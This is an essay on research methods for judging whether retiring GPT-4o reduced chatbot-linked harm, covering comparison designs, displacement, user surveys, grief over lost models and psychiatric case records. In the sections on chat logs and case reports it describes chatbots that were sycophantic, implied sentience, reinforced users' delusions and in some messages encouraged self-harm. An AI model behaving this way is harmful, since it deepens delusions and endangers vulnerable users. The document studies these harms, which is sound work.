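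The restoration strengthens the design because a rival explanation would have to affect only Fable 5's users, begin on 12 June and end on 1 July. Hua also compared the weeks before the release with the suspension. Fable 5 was unavailable in both periods, so the difference should be near zero. It was −2.6 points, with an interval from −6.2 to +1.1. This is compatible with zero but larger than the main estimate, so the study can't detect small effects. The merge rate also could not rise much, because these developers were already getting about 93% of their work merged within a week.

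Losing the model reduced the share of the developers' pull requests that Hua could observe, because the sample included only those whose description credited Claude. That share was 16.5% when Fable 5 was new, 6.7% during the suspension and 8.1% afterwards. A chatbot study would have a similar problem if people confided less in the replacement. Hua repeated the analysis on all the developers' pull requests and found a difference of 0.5 points, but this check is weak because Fable 5 accounted for only 14% of those pull requests in its first days and 2% after its return.

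The comparison group was also unsuitable for a second outcome, the number of pull requests. In a sample of Opus 4.8 users, who served as the comparison group, daily pull requests per user fell from 6.5 before the release to 4.1 during the suspension and 3.4 afterwards, while the figure for Fable 5 users stayed at about 5. Hua attributed the decline to how the control developers had been sampled and did not rely on the comparison. A company could see the same kind of false decline if it chose comparison users because they were active in a certain month.

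### Testing dates when nothing happened

Rerunning the analysis on placebo dates, when nothing happened, can also show whether the two groups were already diverging. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) did this 66 times in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, which tested whether people asked fewer questions on Reddit after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. They compared monthly posts in several kinds of community with posts in 90 hobby communities, using December to May before the launch and the same months after it.

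ChatGPT's launch made no detectable difference to the number of posts in six communities devoted to idle curiosity. Posts there fell by 18.3% relative to the hobby communities, but the average result at the 66 placebo dates was also a fall of about 18%, because these communities had been shrinking at that rate for years. Without the placebo dates, the fall would have looked like an effect of the launch, since chance would rarely produce one so large and a chatbot can answer the kind of questions people post there.

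Before ChatGPT existed, communities for personal support, including forums about grief and suicide, gained about 11% a year relative to the hobby communities. The estimated change at ChatGPT's launch was a fall of about 2%, but the placebo results ranged from a fall of 17% to a rise of 27%, so the estimate is weak evidence about ChatGPT's effect. For 26 communities offering factual advice, the placebo results averaged almost zero, so the comparison was more trustworthy. It ruled out a decline of more than 3.4%.

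The 66 results are not independent, because neighbouring dates share most of their months. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore relied on the average and did not treat the spread as a margin of error. They also tried to correct for the drift, but the corrected estimates were still biased or too noisy to be useful.

A study of GPT-4o would have far fewer placebo dates. The model's remaining users became a separate group only in August 2025, and OpenAI changed the routing of their messages on 3 October. Fewer than 17 weeks passed between that change and the retirement announcement. If each comparison needs four weeks before the placebo date and four after, only two fit without overlapping, and one of those would include Christmas.

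### Staggered rollouts and synthetic controls

A company can also create a comparison by changing its product in some countries before others. In 2023 the petition website Change.org gave an AI writing tool to users in the United States, Britain and Canada 11 weeks before users in Australia. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) found in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* that the tool added about 54 words to the median petition, which had been 110 words long. The share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, but the interval ran from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 1.3.

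Corpus and colleagues checked that the style and success of petitions had followed similar trends in all four countries beforehand. The number of people writing petitions had not followed similar trends, so the researchers didn't use difference-in-differences for that outcome. Likewise, the quality of a chatbot's replies might follow parallel trends in two countries even if their user numbers were growing at different speeds. A comparison based on a rollout by country depends on such checks, unlike one based on random staggering. With Australia as the only comparison, any event confined to Australia could also distort the result.

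A synthetic control reduces this dependence on one group. Researchers combine several unaffected groups, weighting them so that their average closely follows the affected group's past. For example, if 60% of one country's rate plus 40% of another's closely matched the affected country's rate for a year before the change, researchers can use the same weights afterwards to estimate what the rate would have been without the change. Corpus and colleagues added New Zealand and India in this way and got similar results.

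In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Microsoft researchers Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) applied a version of the method to engineers at their company who were using new AI coding tools in one week of January 2026. They built the synthetic control from ten groups of engineers who never used the tools, with 461 days of earlier data. The users merged 24% more pull requests than the synthetic control predicted. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the change had happened the previous October, they found a difference of only −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to +8.6%. They caution that the method can't account for events that affect only the people who adopted the tools.

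They ended their study on 29 April, shortly before Microsoft announced that most engineers would lose one of the tools, Claude Code. Engineers forced to switch would have looked like voluntary adopters of the other tool. A study of a withdrawal can't avoid this problem by stopping early, because it has to examine the weeks when users are forced to switch.

GPT-4o's users may also be too unusual for a synthetic control. In the standard version, the weights are positive and add up to 100%, so the mixture's rate of harmful conversations can't exceed the highest rate among its groups. If GPT-4o's users had a higher rate than every other group, no mixture would match them.

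### When harmful conversations move elsewhere

A comparison can estimate the trend correctly and still miss displacement, in which users move to another model or product and remain at risk there. An earlier mental health service shows how easily this happens. Wadden, August and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Moderation on Online Mental Health Conversations*, studied an app on which people discussed their problems with one another. Its developers closed it and later launched a similar app with a paid, trained moderator in every conversation. The share of users' messages containing toxic language fell from 5.2% to 1.0%, while users wrote about twice as many messages per conversation and expressed anxiety and sadness more openly.

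Moderation could plausibly explain a fall as large as this one, from 5.2% to 1.0%, and the researchers found that the topics were similar on both apps. But the study had no group that kept the old app over the same period. The apps were also eight months apart, and almost all the second app's users were new. The developers emailed the old users, but fewer than ten tried the new app. The figures therefore compare two services and don't show what happened to the people who lost the first, who could all have moved to a worse forum without changing the result.

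To measure displacement, researchers have to follow people across services. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) examines what happened when Parler, a social network popular with conspiracy theorists and far-right extremists, went offline from 11 January to 25 February 2021. The researchers used data from paid volunteers who let a research company track their computers or phones, and compared 344 active Parler users with 652 similar people who used other fringe networks.

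| Change in the chance of using a service on a given day | Computers | Phones |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 points | −17.6 points |
| Other fringe networks | +10.9 points | +15.9 points |
| All fringe networks together | No significant change | No significant change |

Parler's own records would have shown almost complete success. Displacement isn't always so complete, though. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* found that people who moved from two banned Reddit communities to the website Voat generally posted less there. But *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* cites a finding that people banned from Twitter and Reddit became more active and more toxic after joining the network Gab.

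None of these cases establishes how many chatbot users would leave. Someone who loses GPT-4o still has another model in the same app, so they have less reason to leave than Parler's users had. But a person attached to GPT-4o's manner may look hard for something similar, and Wu found that alternatives were a distinct theme in the protests.

If researchers can't follow everyone, they can count the users who leave and calculate how many of them would need to have harmful conversations elsewhere to cancel the benefit. In the first example, the share of a model's users who have a harmful conversation each week falls from 1.2% to 0.9%. If the model had 100,000 users, subtraction predicts that 1,220 would have had a harmful conversation each week if it had stayed. After the retirement, 10,000 users leave, and 0.9% of the remaining 90,000, or 810 people, have a harmful conversation each week.

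| Leavers' weekly rate on other services | Affected leavers | All affected people | Change from 1,220 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 810 | −34% |
| 2% | 200 | 1,010 | −17% |
| 4% | 400 | 1,210 | −1% |
| 8% | 800 | 1,610 | +32% |

If the leavers' rate had already been 4.1% before the retirement, departures alone would explain the fall from 1.2% to 0.9%, because the people who stayed would have had a rate of about 0.9% all along. A rate of 4.1% is far above the 1.2% average, but the people most at risk could also be the most likely to leave.

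The company can calculate the leavers' earlier rate from its logs, but it needs outside information to learn what happened after they left. If a survey of 1,000 leavers found a rate of 2%, the margin of error would be about 0.9 points. That would be precise enough to show that some benefit remained, provided that respondents were typical of leavers and could recognise a harmful conversation. The survey should also include people who stayed, because some will keep using ChatGPT for work but have their late-night conversations with another chatbot.

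## Surveys and public posts about losing a model

Losing a familiar model can itself cause distress. A count of distressed users in the weeks after a withdrawal may therefore include people grieving for the old model, which can hide any reduction in the harm that model was causing. Outsiders can't read these users' conversations, but they can survey the users and read their public posts.

### Replika in February 2023

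Replika is an app that gives each user an AI companion, and roughly half of its users treat theirs as a romantic partner. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered its developer to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere, without warning. Companions that used to flirt back now replied "let's change the subject". On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before February restore the old version.

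In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023 and searched them for phrases that suggest mental health problems, such as "I feel alone" and "I want to die".

| | Before (33 days) | After (26 days) | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 3,072 | 9,721 | 3 |
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 | 4 |
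| Posts mentioning mental health | 4 | 63 | 16 |
| Share of posts mentioning mental health | 0.13% | 0.65% | 5 |

The count rose sixteenfold partly because the forums became much busier. The share removes that effect, but it can hide a real increase. Posts containing the word "refund" went from 3 to 321. If similar complaints had raised the total to 60,000 posts, the 63 posts that mentioned mental health would have been 0.11% of it, and the share would have fallen even though the count had risen greatly. A study should therefore give both figures. Neither gives the number of people who mentioned mental health, since 3,784 users wrote the 12,793 posts.

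The fivefold rise is also imprecise because there were only four posts beforehand. If the posts are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 14 times. The researchers also read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious problems such as depression. Only 34 explicitly mentioned mental health struggles, but 32 of those 34 linked the struggles to changes in Replika.

De Freitas and colleagues compared the February update with the same date in 2022 and with another Replika update, Ask Replika, in June 2023. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points around the February update, but fell by 1 point around the 2022 date and by 4 points around Ask Replika. The time of year and ordinary annoyance with updates are therefore poor explanations for the rise. But news of the Italian order broke on the day the posts changed, and neither comparison can separate the effect of that news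 from the effect of the update.

The team also ran an experiment in which it randomly assigned 320 users of companion apps to imagine either an update or no change. Those who imagined that their companion had turned cold rated their mourning at 51 out of 100, against 8 for those who imagined no change. Mourning after the cold update was 39 when the company in the story also let users go back to the old companion. In another experiment, with 302 users, even an improvement could feel like a loss. Users rated their mourning at 40 when the companion had become able to love hundreds of other users at the same time, compared with 21 when it had only become better at understanding language and 14 when it hadn't changed.

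People may be bad at predicting how they would feel about a real update, though, and reporting mourning on a rating scale is very different from having a mental health crisis. If the result also holds for real losses, OpenAI's decision to restore GPT-4o for paying users in August 2025 spared them some grief that free users felt.

De Freitas's team has since studied ChatGPT as well as Replika. *Chatbot attachment issues*, a Harvard Gazette article (Boles, 2026), reports the team's analysis of 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each company's update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT when GPT-5 arrived. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% of those about Replika and 15% of those about ChatGPT also mentioned mental health. These percentages are much higher than the earlier paper's 0.65%,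 mainly because they cover only posts that expressed such a loss.

The Replika baseline has also changed. The daily averages in the 2024 paper imply that about 25% of posts were negative before the update, but the newer figure is 13% for almost the same period. The difference probably comes from a different classifier or selection of posts. With the lower baseline, the rise in negative posts looks like 25 points instead of 13.

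### Nineteen disruptions together

Other events around the time of a single update could also affect what people post, so *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) pooled 19 occasions on which a company changed or discontinued an AI that people used as a companion. The study ran an interrupted time series analysis on 7.1 million posts and comments from Reddit forums about these products, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. It adjusted for wider trends using posts in forums about films, mental health and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa.

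On average, the odds of a post expressing anxiety rose by 10% at the change, the odds of it expressing stress by 6%, and the odds of it expressing suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. If 1% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts beforehand, about 1.11% would have done so afterwards. The 95% interval for suicidal thoughts runs from a 1% fall in the odds to a 25% rise, so the evidence for a rise is only suggestive.

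The kind of change seems to matter more. Do and colleagues separated changes that took away something users' relationship with the chatbot depended on, such as the removal of GPT-4o, from milder ones, such as GPT-4o's sycophantic update in April 2025. The immediate change in the odds of suicidal expression was 46% higher for the removals than for the milder changes, with an interval from 10% to 91%. Loneliness rose more when the company gave users no practical help with the transition, such as a way to export their conversations.

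These averages probably overstate what a typical update does. The study by Do and colleagues included a change only if users lost access altogether or there was a record of them reacting badly. It also measured what whole forums wrote, and a forum can attract different writers when its users are upset.

### The #Keep4o protests

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts, written between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and sorted the posts into ten overlapping categories. About 27% of posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described a practical dependence on it, for example in creative work, and 6% did both, while well over half did neither.

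These are shares of posts, and the ten busiest accounts wrote 28% of the posts. One account posted 79 times, while more than half of the accounts posted once, so the share of protesters who felt attached to GPT-4o could be well above or below 27%.

Lai also searched the posts for language about losing a choice. Only 72 (5%) stated outright that OpenAI had taken a choice away, and 31 of those used words such as "forced". Of those 31 posts, 16 (52%) also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of the other posts. Language about grief and friendship was no more common among them. So some of the anger was about how OpenAI made the change, and more notice or a way to keep the model might have prevented it. However, 31 posts is a small sample, and Lai's word search missed many relevant posts.

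*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), which analysed discussions in five Reddit forums about AI companions, also found that people's reactions depended on whom they held responsible and whether they thought the change was final. In August 2025 users could still hope to get GPT-4o back, so their grief then may not reliably predict how users grieved in February 2026.

Wu followed the hashtag from August 2025 to the end of March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model related to GPT-4o, classified the posts. Of the 57,419 that were clear enough to classify, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each post could be assigned up to two reasons.

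| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason | Share of all classifiable posts |
|---|---|---|
| Trust or a continuing relationship | 37% | 15% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 31% | 12% |
| Users' rights | 29% | 12% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% | 11% |
| Personalised help or a shared history of work | 11% | 5% |

Attachment is the most common category in both studies, but its share of posts is 37%, 27% or 15%, depending on who classified them and which posts are included in the total.

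Posting peaked around the retirement in February 2026, although the replacement in August 2025 affected far more people. The volume of protest therefore does not measure how many people lost the model.

### Evidence that GPT-4o helped people

Many of the people who protested losing a model said it had helped them. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, mental health accounted for 14% of Reddit posts about ChatGPT's positive effects before GPT-4o's launch and 41% after it. These shares don't measure how much of the benefit was to mental health, because people tend to post about what is new or moves them. Posts about programming, for example, became rarer as it turned into a routine use. The paper also cites OpenAI's finding that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional matters.

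Two GPT-4o users, Duchesne and Xu (2025), made the most detailed case for the model in *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey*. The survey gathered 645 valid responses in December 2025, while paying users could still select GPT-4o. Among 362 GPT-4o users with a disability or health condition, 236 (65%) called it a significant or essential aid. Of 78 autistic users, 90% agreed that it worked as a "cognitive bridge" that helped them process information and deal with other people.

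Respondents also rated, from 1 to 10, how well their lives were going at three different times, giving all three ratings at once in December. Current users with conditions recalled a rise of 4.1 points once they had stable access to GPT-4o, then a fall of 4.1 after OpenAI first removed the model on 7 August and later began routing some messages away from it. Those without conditions recalled a rise of 3.0 and a fall of 3.8, so they rated their lives lower than before they had used it. They may have come to depend on the model. People who were angry in December may also have remembered the summer as better than it was.

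Duchesne and Xu say they belong to the #keep4o community. They recruited people through its hashtag and a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT, and told them their answers would support advocacy. Someone who became delusional through using GPT-4o and then stopped would have been unlikely to see the survey.

One of its most striking results is that, of the current GPT-4o users with conditions who had looked for another model to meet their needs, 95% had not found an adequate one. This is partly a selection effect, because people who did find one had less reason to keep using GPT-4o, so few of them would be in that group.

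Duchesne and Xu liken the benefit to that of antidepressants or exercise. They base this on a correlation in which respondents who relied more on GPT-4o reported more improvement. Reliance and the other factors they considered together explained 8% to 12% of the differences between people. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show that GPT-4o caused the improvement.

The 236 respondents were self-selected, but their answers still matter. If they answered honestly, they stood to lose something from a withdrawal, and a study that counts only harmful conversations would leave that loss out. The survey can't establish how typical they were. If 100,000 people were still choosing GPT-4o and all 236 respondents were among them, the respondents would be about 0.2% of its users. The true share who relied on it could be anywhere from that figure to a large majority.

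### How surveys treat people who leave

Researchers who survey people twice have to decide how to treat those who stopped using the chatbot in between. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and heard from 439 of them again about a year later, when 108 of the 439 had stopped using it. The study didn't involve taking a model away, but researchers surveying users about a withdrawal would face the same decision.

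Zhang and colleagues included the 108 people who had stopped using chatbots in the main analysis, recording them as having no use at the second survey. They found consistent results when they repeated the analysis with only the 331 who had continued. In both analyses, people who used chatbots more intensively or in more personal ways at the second survey tended to have lower well-being, and people with lower well-being tended to spend less time with others in person. The associations were small, and lower well-being may also lead people to use chatbots more.

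Recording zero use is correct for someone who has given up chatbots altogether, but not for someone who has moved from Character.AI to ChatGPT. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 108 include people who switched, because it describes them in one place as having stopped using Character.AI and in another as no longer using chatbots.

The value assumed for people who leave matters even more when the outcome is a harmful conversation. Zhang and colleagues assumed a value only for leavers' chatbot use, and asked leavers directly about their well-being. A company that enters "no harmful conversations" for everyone who leaves assumes the result it wants to measure. In an invented example with the same group sizes, 44 of 439 people (10%) have a harmful conversation each week before a withdrawal, and 24 of them are among the 108 who will leave. The new model is no better, so the 20 who stay still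 have harmful conversations each week.

| Treatment of the 108 leavers | Affected afterwards | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 20 of 331 | 6.0% |
| Count them all as unaffected | 20 of 439 | 4.6% |
| Assume their risk hasn't changed | 44 of 439 | 10.0% |
| Ask them, and 15 report harmful conversations elsewhere | 35 of 439 | 8.0% |

The first two methods make a replacement that had no effect appear to have cut harmful conversations by 40% or more. Only the last method uses information about what happened to the people who left.

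People who never answer the second survey are a bigger problem, because researchers don't even know whether they stopped using the chatbot. Zhang and colleagues lost 743 people, or 63%, mostly because they were no longer active on the website used for recruitment. People with higher well-being and more intensive chatbot use at the start were less likely to return. The researchers applied a Heckman correction, which uses each person's first answers to estimate their chance of returning and adjusts the results to match. It can't fully correct for reasons for dropping out that the first survey didn't capture, such as a crisis in the intervening year.

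### Individual accounts and total numbers

First-hand reports are good evidence that some people suffered. They are also often the only evidence of why, since a company's logs may show only that an account is no longer used. Of the 124 former GPT-4o users who told Duchesne and Xu about leaving ChatGPT, 97% gave routing as a reason, which suggests that some of the people most attached to the model left before OpenAI retired it.

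People's accounts can also show where they went. Lee and colleagues found that some people with AI partners recreated them on other companies' chatbots, but only 2.3% of posts in Wu's collection were mainly about alternatives. People who quietly switch to another chatbot have little reason to post under a hashtag used to demand the old model's return, so the low figure is weak evidence of how many moved.

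Public posts don't show how many people are affected by losing a model. People in forums about AI relationships naturally talk a lot about losing one. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) found that coping with model updates and loss made up 17% of discussions in one such forum. That percentage can't be used to estimate how common such loss is among ChatGPT users, most of whom would never visit the forum. Star ratings for Character.AI have the same weakness, since people choose whether to leave a review.

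Open surveys also attract false respondents. Lee and colleagues received 502 responses to theirs and kept 43 after removing spam and answers they judged implausible. They treated reports of relationships lasting several years as a warning sign, because people have only recently begun using general chatbots as companions. This check is sensible, but it makes the sample depend partly on what the researchers expected. They therefore used the survey to understand people's experiences, not to estimate how common those experiences were.

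Public posts also can't show the net effect of a withdrawal. People who miss GPT-4o know what they lost, but someone who never developed a delusion because GPT-5 questioned their ideas can't know that GPT-4o might have encouraged those ideas, so they have nothing to post about. Even if every post expressed grief, the withdrawal could still have helped more people than it hurt.

### The first weeks and the later months

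Grief and relief probably change at different rates after a model is withdrawn. In the invented example below, a company withdraws a model from 10,000 users. Grief puts 40 more of them in distress in the first week, and this number halves every week. The old model had been keeping 15 people in distress at any time, and their relief is immediate and lasting.

| Week after the withdrawal | Added by grief | Removed with the old model | Net change in people in distress |
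|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +40 | −15 | +25 |
| 2 | +20 | −15 | +5 |
| 3 | +10 | −15 | −5 |
| 4 | +5 | −15 | −10 |
| 13 onwards | about 0 | −15 | −15 |

Studies of different periods would correctly find different effects. A study of the first two weeks would find an average of 15 more people in distress each week, and one of the first four weeks would find about 4 more. A study that began in the fourth month would find 15 fewer.

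The published studies cover only the early period. Lai's posts cover nine days, Do and colleagues stopped 14 days after each change, and De Freitas and colleagues had 26 days of posts in their first study and 30 in their second. Do and colleagues estimated that stress eased by about 0.4% a day, which would cancel the initial rise in roughly 15 days, but the interval for that estimate included zero, so stress may not have eased.

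Researchers could report results for two windows, for example the first four weeks and months four to six, and choose both before looking at the data. The notice period would need its own window, as in a study of trends. A rise in distress that appears only in the first window would suggest a passing reaction. If it persists into the second, people may have lost support they haven't been able to replace. People who have become more isolated could also show little change at first and then slowly get worse.

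The second window is harder to interpret because ChatGPT has usually changed again by the fourth month, so researchers need a comparison group and have to follow the same people throughout. Posting under #keep4o declined gradually after February 2026, but people may have recovered, given up on getting the model back or gone elsewhere to talk about it.

After the August 2025 replacement, paying users could get GPT-4o back within days, so only free users can provide clean data for the later period. Months four to six after the February retirement ended in August 2026, so a survey that starts now would rely on people's memories of that period, with the same risk of distortion as in Duchesne and Xu's ratings.

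Averaging the two windows would hide a value judgment about whether later benefits can offset early harm. In the example, it takes until the sixth week for the weeks of distress prevented to exceed the weeks of distress caused, and from then on the withdrawal looks better the longer the study runs. But if someone attempts suicide in the first week, lower distress among other people six months later does not undo it. The early window therefore needs its own count of severe outcomes, however good the later figures are.

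## Case collections and health records

Psychotic episodes, hospital stays and suicide attempts linked to chatbots should also have become rarer if replacing GPT-4o protected people. Evidence about these outcomes comes from donated chat logs, a support group's collection of cases, doctors' reports on single patients and hospital records.

### From a reply to a hospital record

A bad reply appears in a hospital's records only if the user believes it or acts on it, then becomes seriously ill and reaches a psychiatric service, where a clinician learns about the chatbot and writes it down. The invented figures below show how many people can drop out along the way.

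| Stage | Share of the previous stage | People |
|---|---|---|
| Have a harmful conversation | – | 100,000 |
| Adopt a false belief or sink deeper into one | 10% | 10,000 |
| Become seriously ill | 5% | 500 |
| Receive psychiatric care | 50% | 250 |
| Have a clinician who notes the chatbot | 20% | 50 |

If a new model halves the number of harmful conversations and nothing else changes, the number of cases the hospital has on file falls from 50 to 25. But if clinicians also start asking about chatbots, and note them in 40% of cases instead of 20%, the hospital will still have 50 cases on file.

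These steps also take time. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*, a case report by Østergaard (2026), describes a man in his twenties who became severely manic over eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital three months after the start of a chat log in which a bot suggested that she had supernatural powers. Her parents found the log only because they had confiscated her phone, and her doctors might otherwise never have known about the chatbot.

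Because of such delays, some people who reached hospital in September 2025 would have been talking to GPT-4o in July. A study that counted every case after 7 August as a GPT-5 case would attribute their cases to the wrong model. Individual cases can also be hard to date. A former prison officer whom Agence France-Presse interviewed for a report in Daily Sabah began developing grand scientific theories with ChatGPT in April 2025. When GPT-5 arrived, he found a way to return to the older model, and he didn't start to doubt his theories until the autumn.

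### Chat logs from 19 people

Chat logs can fill in the early part of this chain. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026), a study led from Stanford University, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm. DelusionEval replayed the same kind of material. Some of the 19 volunteered through an online survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group. A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

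The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages and implied that they were sentient in 21%. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help after 56% of these messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after about 10%. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Researchers can learn from a chat log what a chatbot wrote before such a death, which they rarely can from a hospital record, but not whether different replies would have prevented it.

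GPT-4o accounted for 81.0% of the chats and GPT-5 for 11.8%, which is close to what one would expect if the two models were equally dangerous. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, and the researchers collected logs from September 2025 to January 2026. Someone who used the default model at a steady pace from GPT-4o's release until mid-November 2025 would have had about 82% of their chats with GPT-4o.

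Moore and colleagues say they have too little data to conclude that the models differ, though they found sycophancy and delusional content in the GPT-5 chats too. They couldn't identify the model for nine of the 19 people, so at most ten can contribute to a comparison. Even with more logs, the comparison would be biased. Many of these people may already have been delusional by the time they reached GPT-5, which would make its conversations harder. The researchers also excluded logs that showed no signs of delusion, so the study would leave out anyone whom GPT-5 had steered away from delusion.

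### What "most cases involved GPT-4o" means

The Human Line Project began in 2025 as a handful of people talking on Reddit, after a relative of its Canadian founder, Etienne Brisson, became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient. Futurism reported just over 50 submissions to the project in 2025, and Michigan Public (2026) put its membership at around 200 in January, including friends and relatives of the people affected. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reported that the project had collected roughly 300 cases of chatbot-related delusion by the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o, and that most of them involved that model. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reported that the collection had grown to almost 450 stories from 31 countries by June.

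The collection therefore grew by about half in the four months after the retirement. This doesn't mean that the retirement failed, because a running total can't fall even if harm stops completely, and some of the new stories may concern events from 2025. A before-and-after comparison would require the date each person's problems began and the model they were using at the time.

They would also need a denominator, because a risk is the number of cases divided by the number of people exposed. The length of exposure matters here too. In the invented example below, a support group has 300 cases, 80% of which involve the old model.

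| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 125 million |
| Months in service | 15 | 3 |
| User-months | 1,500 million | 375 million |
| Cases | 240 | 60 |
| **Cases per 100 million user-months** | **16** | **16** |

The old model has four times as many cases because people used it for four times as long, and the risk per user-month is the same. But if another 60 people have become delusional while using the new model and haven't yet found the support group, the new model's true rate is 32 per 100 million user-months, twice the old model's. The old model would still account for two thirds of all cases.

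User-months are a crude measure because one person may send two messages a month and another may talk to the chatbot for 16 hours a day, as the former prison officer did. If GPT-4o attracted more heavy users, a rate per hour of use would make it look safer than a rate per user. But if they spent so long with it because of its manner, the hourly rate would hide part of the harm.

A collection of cases is more useful for finding out what can go wrong. Brisson told Mills Rodrigo that only about 5% of the conversations that ended in delusion or psychosis had started with someone seeking therapy. The sample is self-selected, as Mills Rodrigo notes, but it gives companies a reason to look for harm beyond conversations about mental health. Brisson also said that new cases were still emerging after OpenAI's changes and that more people had recently begun to spiral while using the chatbot Grok. The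 Grok cases are an early warning of possible displacement, though Grok's growth could produce the same pattern.

### What a single patient can show

In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis or mania who became psychotic while using GPT-4o and relapsed after moving to GPT-5. After 36 hours without sleep, she asked GPT-4o to help her find a digital version of her dead brother. It warned her that it could not replace him, but also told her about "digital resurrection tools" and assured her that she wasn't crazy. She was in a psychiatric hospital within hours of a second sleepless night with the chatbot. Her delusions resolved with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days.

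Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted a stimulant for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. She went back to ChatGPT, which had moved her to GPT-5, and found it "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after losing sleep on a trip, she again believed she was in contact with her brother. She spent three more days in hospital.

This case shows that moving to GPT-5 does not always prevent a relapse. It can't show that GPT-5 caused the relapse, because lost sleep, the stimulant and the end of her antipsychotic treatment could each have contributed. It also can't show that GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4o, because with GPT-4o she might have relapsed sooner or stayed in hospital longer the second time. She said GPT-5 was harder to manipulate, which is consistent with the replay tests, but a more resistant model may make little difference to someone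 determined to get a particular answer.

The man in Østergaard's report had fewer other possible causes for his illness. He had no personal or family history of mental illness, he didn't use drugs, and a physical examination found nothing wrong. He started by using ChatGPT for his master's thesis and came to believe that he had a method of predicting the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs, an idea that ChatGPT consistently reinforced. Seven months after leaving hospital, he was well and working full time. These details make it more plausible that the chatbot contributed to his illness, but people often have their first manic episode in early adulthood, and mania itself can make someone talk to a chatbot day and night.

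Other cases have an obvious main cause, such as substance use. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. Even if a safer model could not have prevented his psychosis, it might have shortened the episode or got him to a doctor sooner. A count of new cases would not show that benefit.

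### Psychiatric records in Tennessee and Denmark

Unlike case collections, hospital records provide a denominator. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched patient notes dated December 2022 to mid-April 2026 at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. Among 215,712 patients who had received mental health care, they found 73 with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and a relevant mention of AI in their notes. Two researchers read the notes and sorted the patients into three groups.

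| Group | Patients | In their first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use made the psychosis worse | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Delusions about AI, with no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |
| Neutral use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |

The first group is 0.013% of all patients in mental health care, or about one in 7,700. The 61% describes only these 28 people. Calculating the share of first-episode patients whom a chatbot harmed would require the total number of first-episode patients. Because there are so few cases, the 95% interval for the 61% is wide, from about 42% to 76%.

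A first psychotic episode also doesn't mean that the person had been well. Twenty-five of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication before, and 16 had stayed in a psychiatric hospital. The researchers judged that the chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases and had amplified existing symptoms in 18. Bergson and colleagues suggest that first-episode patients may be especially vulnerable. Clinicians may also look harder for an explanation when someone becomes psychotic for the first time, and so be more likely to record a chatbot's role.

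Clinicians documented 24 of the 28 cases after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. If they had documented cases at a constant rate, about 16 would have fallen in that period, which makes up 57% of the time studied. The excess of eight is weak evidence that GPT-4o was responsible, since far more people were using chatbots by then. The period also includes eight months in which GPT-5 and its successors were the default, and clinicians named ChatGPT in their notes for only 15 of the 28 cases. Bergson and colleagues say their design can't establish causation.

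Dividing the cases at August 2025 instead would be more relevant to the replacement, but there are too few cases to compare. After GPT-4o's release, the hospital recorded about one case a month. At that rate, the eight months after GPT-5 became the default would bring about eight cases if the risk had not changed and about four if it had halved. But even with an unchanged risk, four or fewer cases would occur about 10% of the time. A study would need many hospitals to distinguish a halved risk from an unchanged one.

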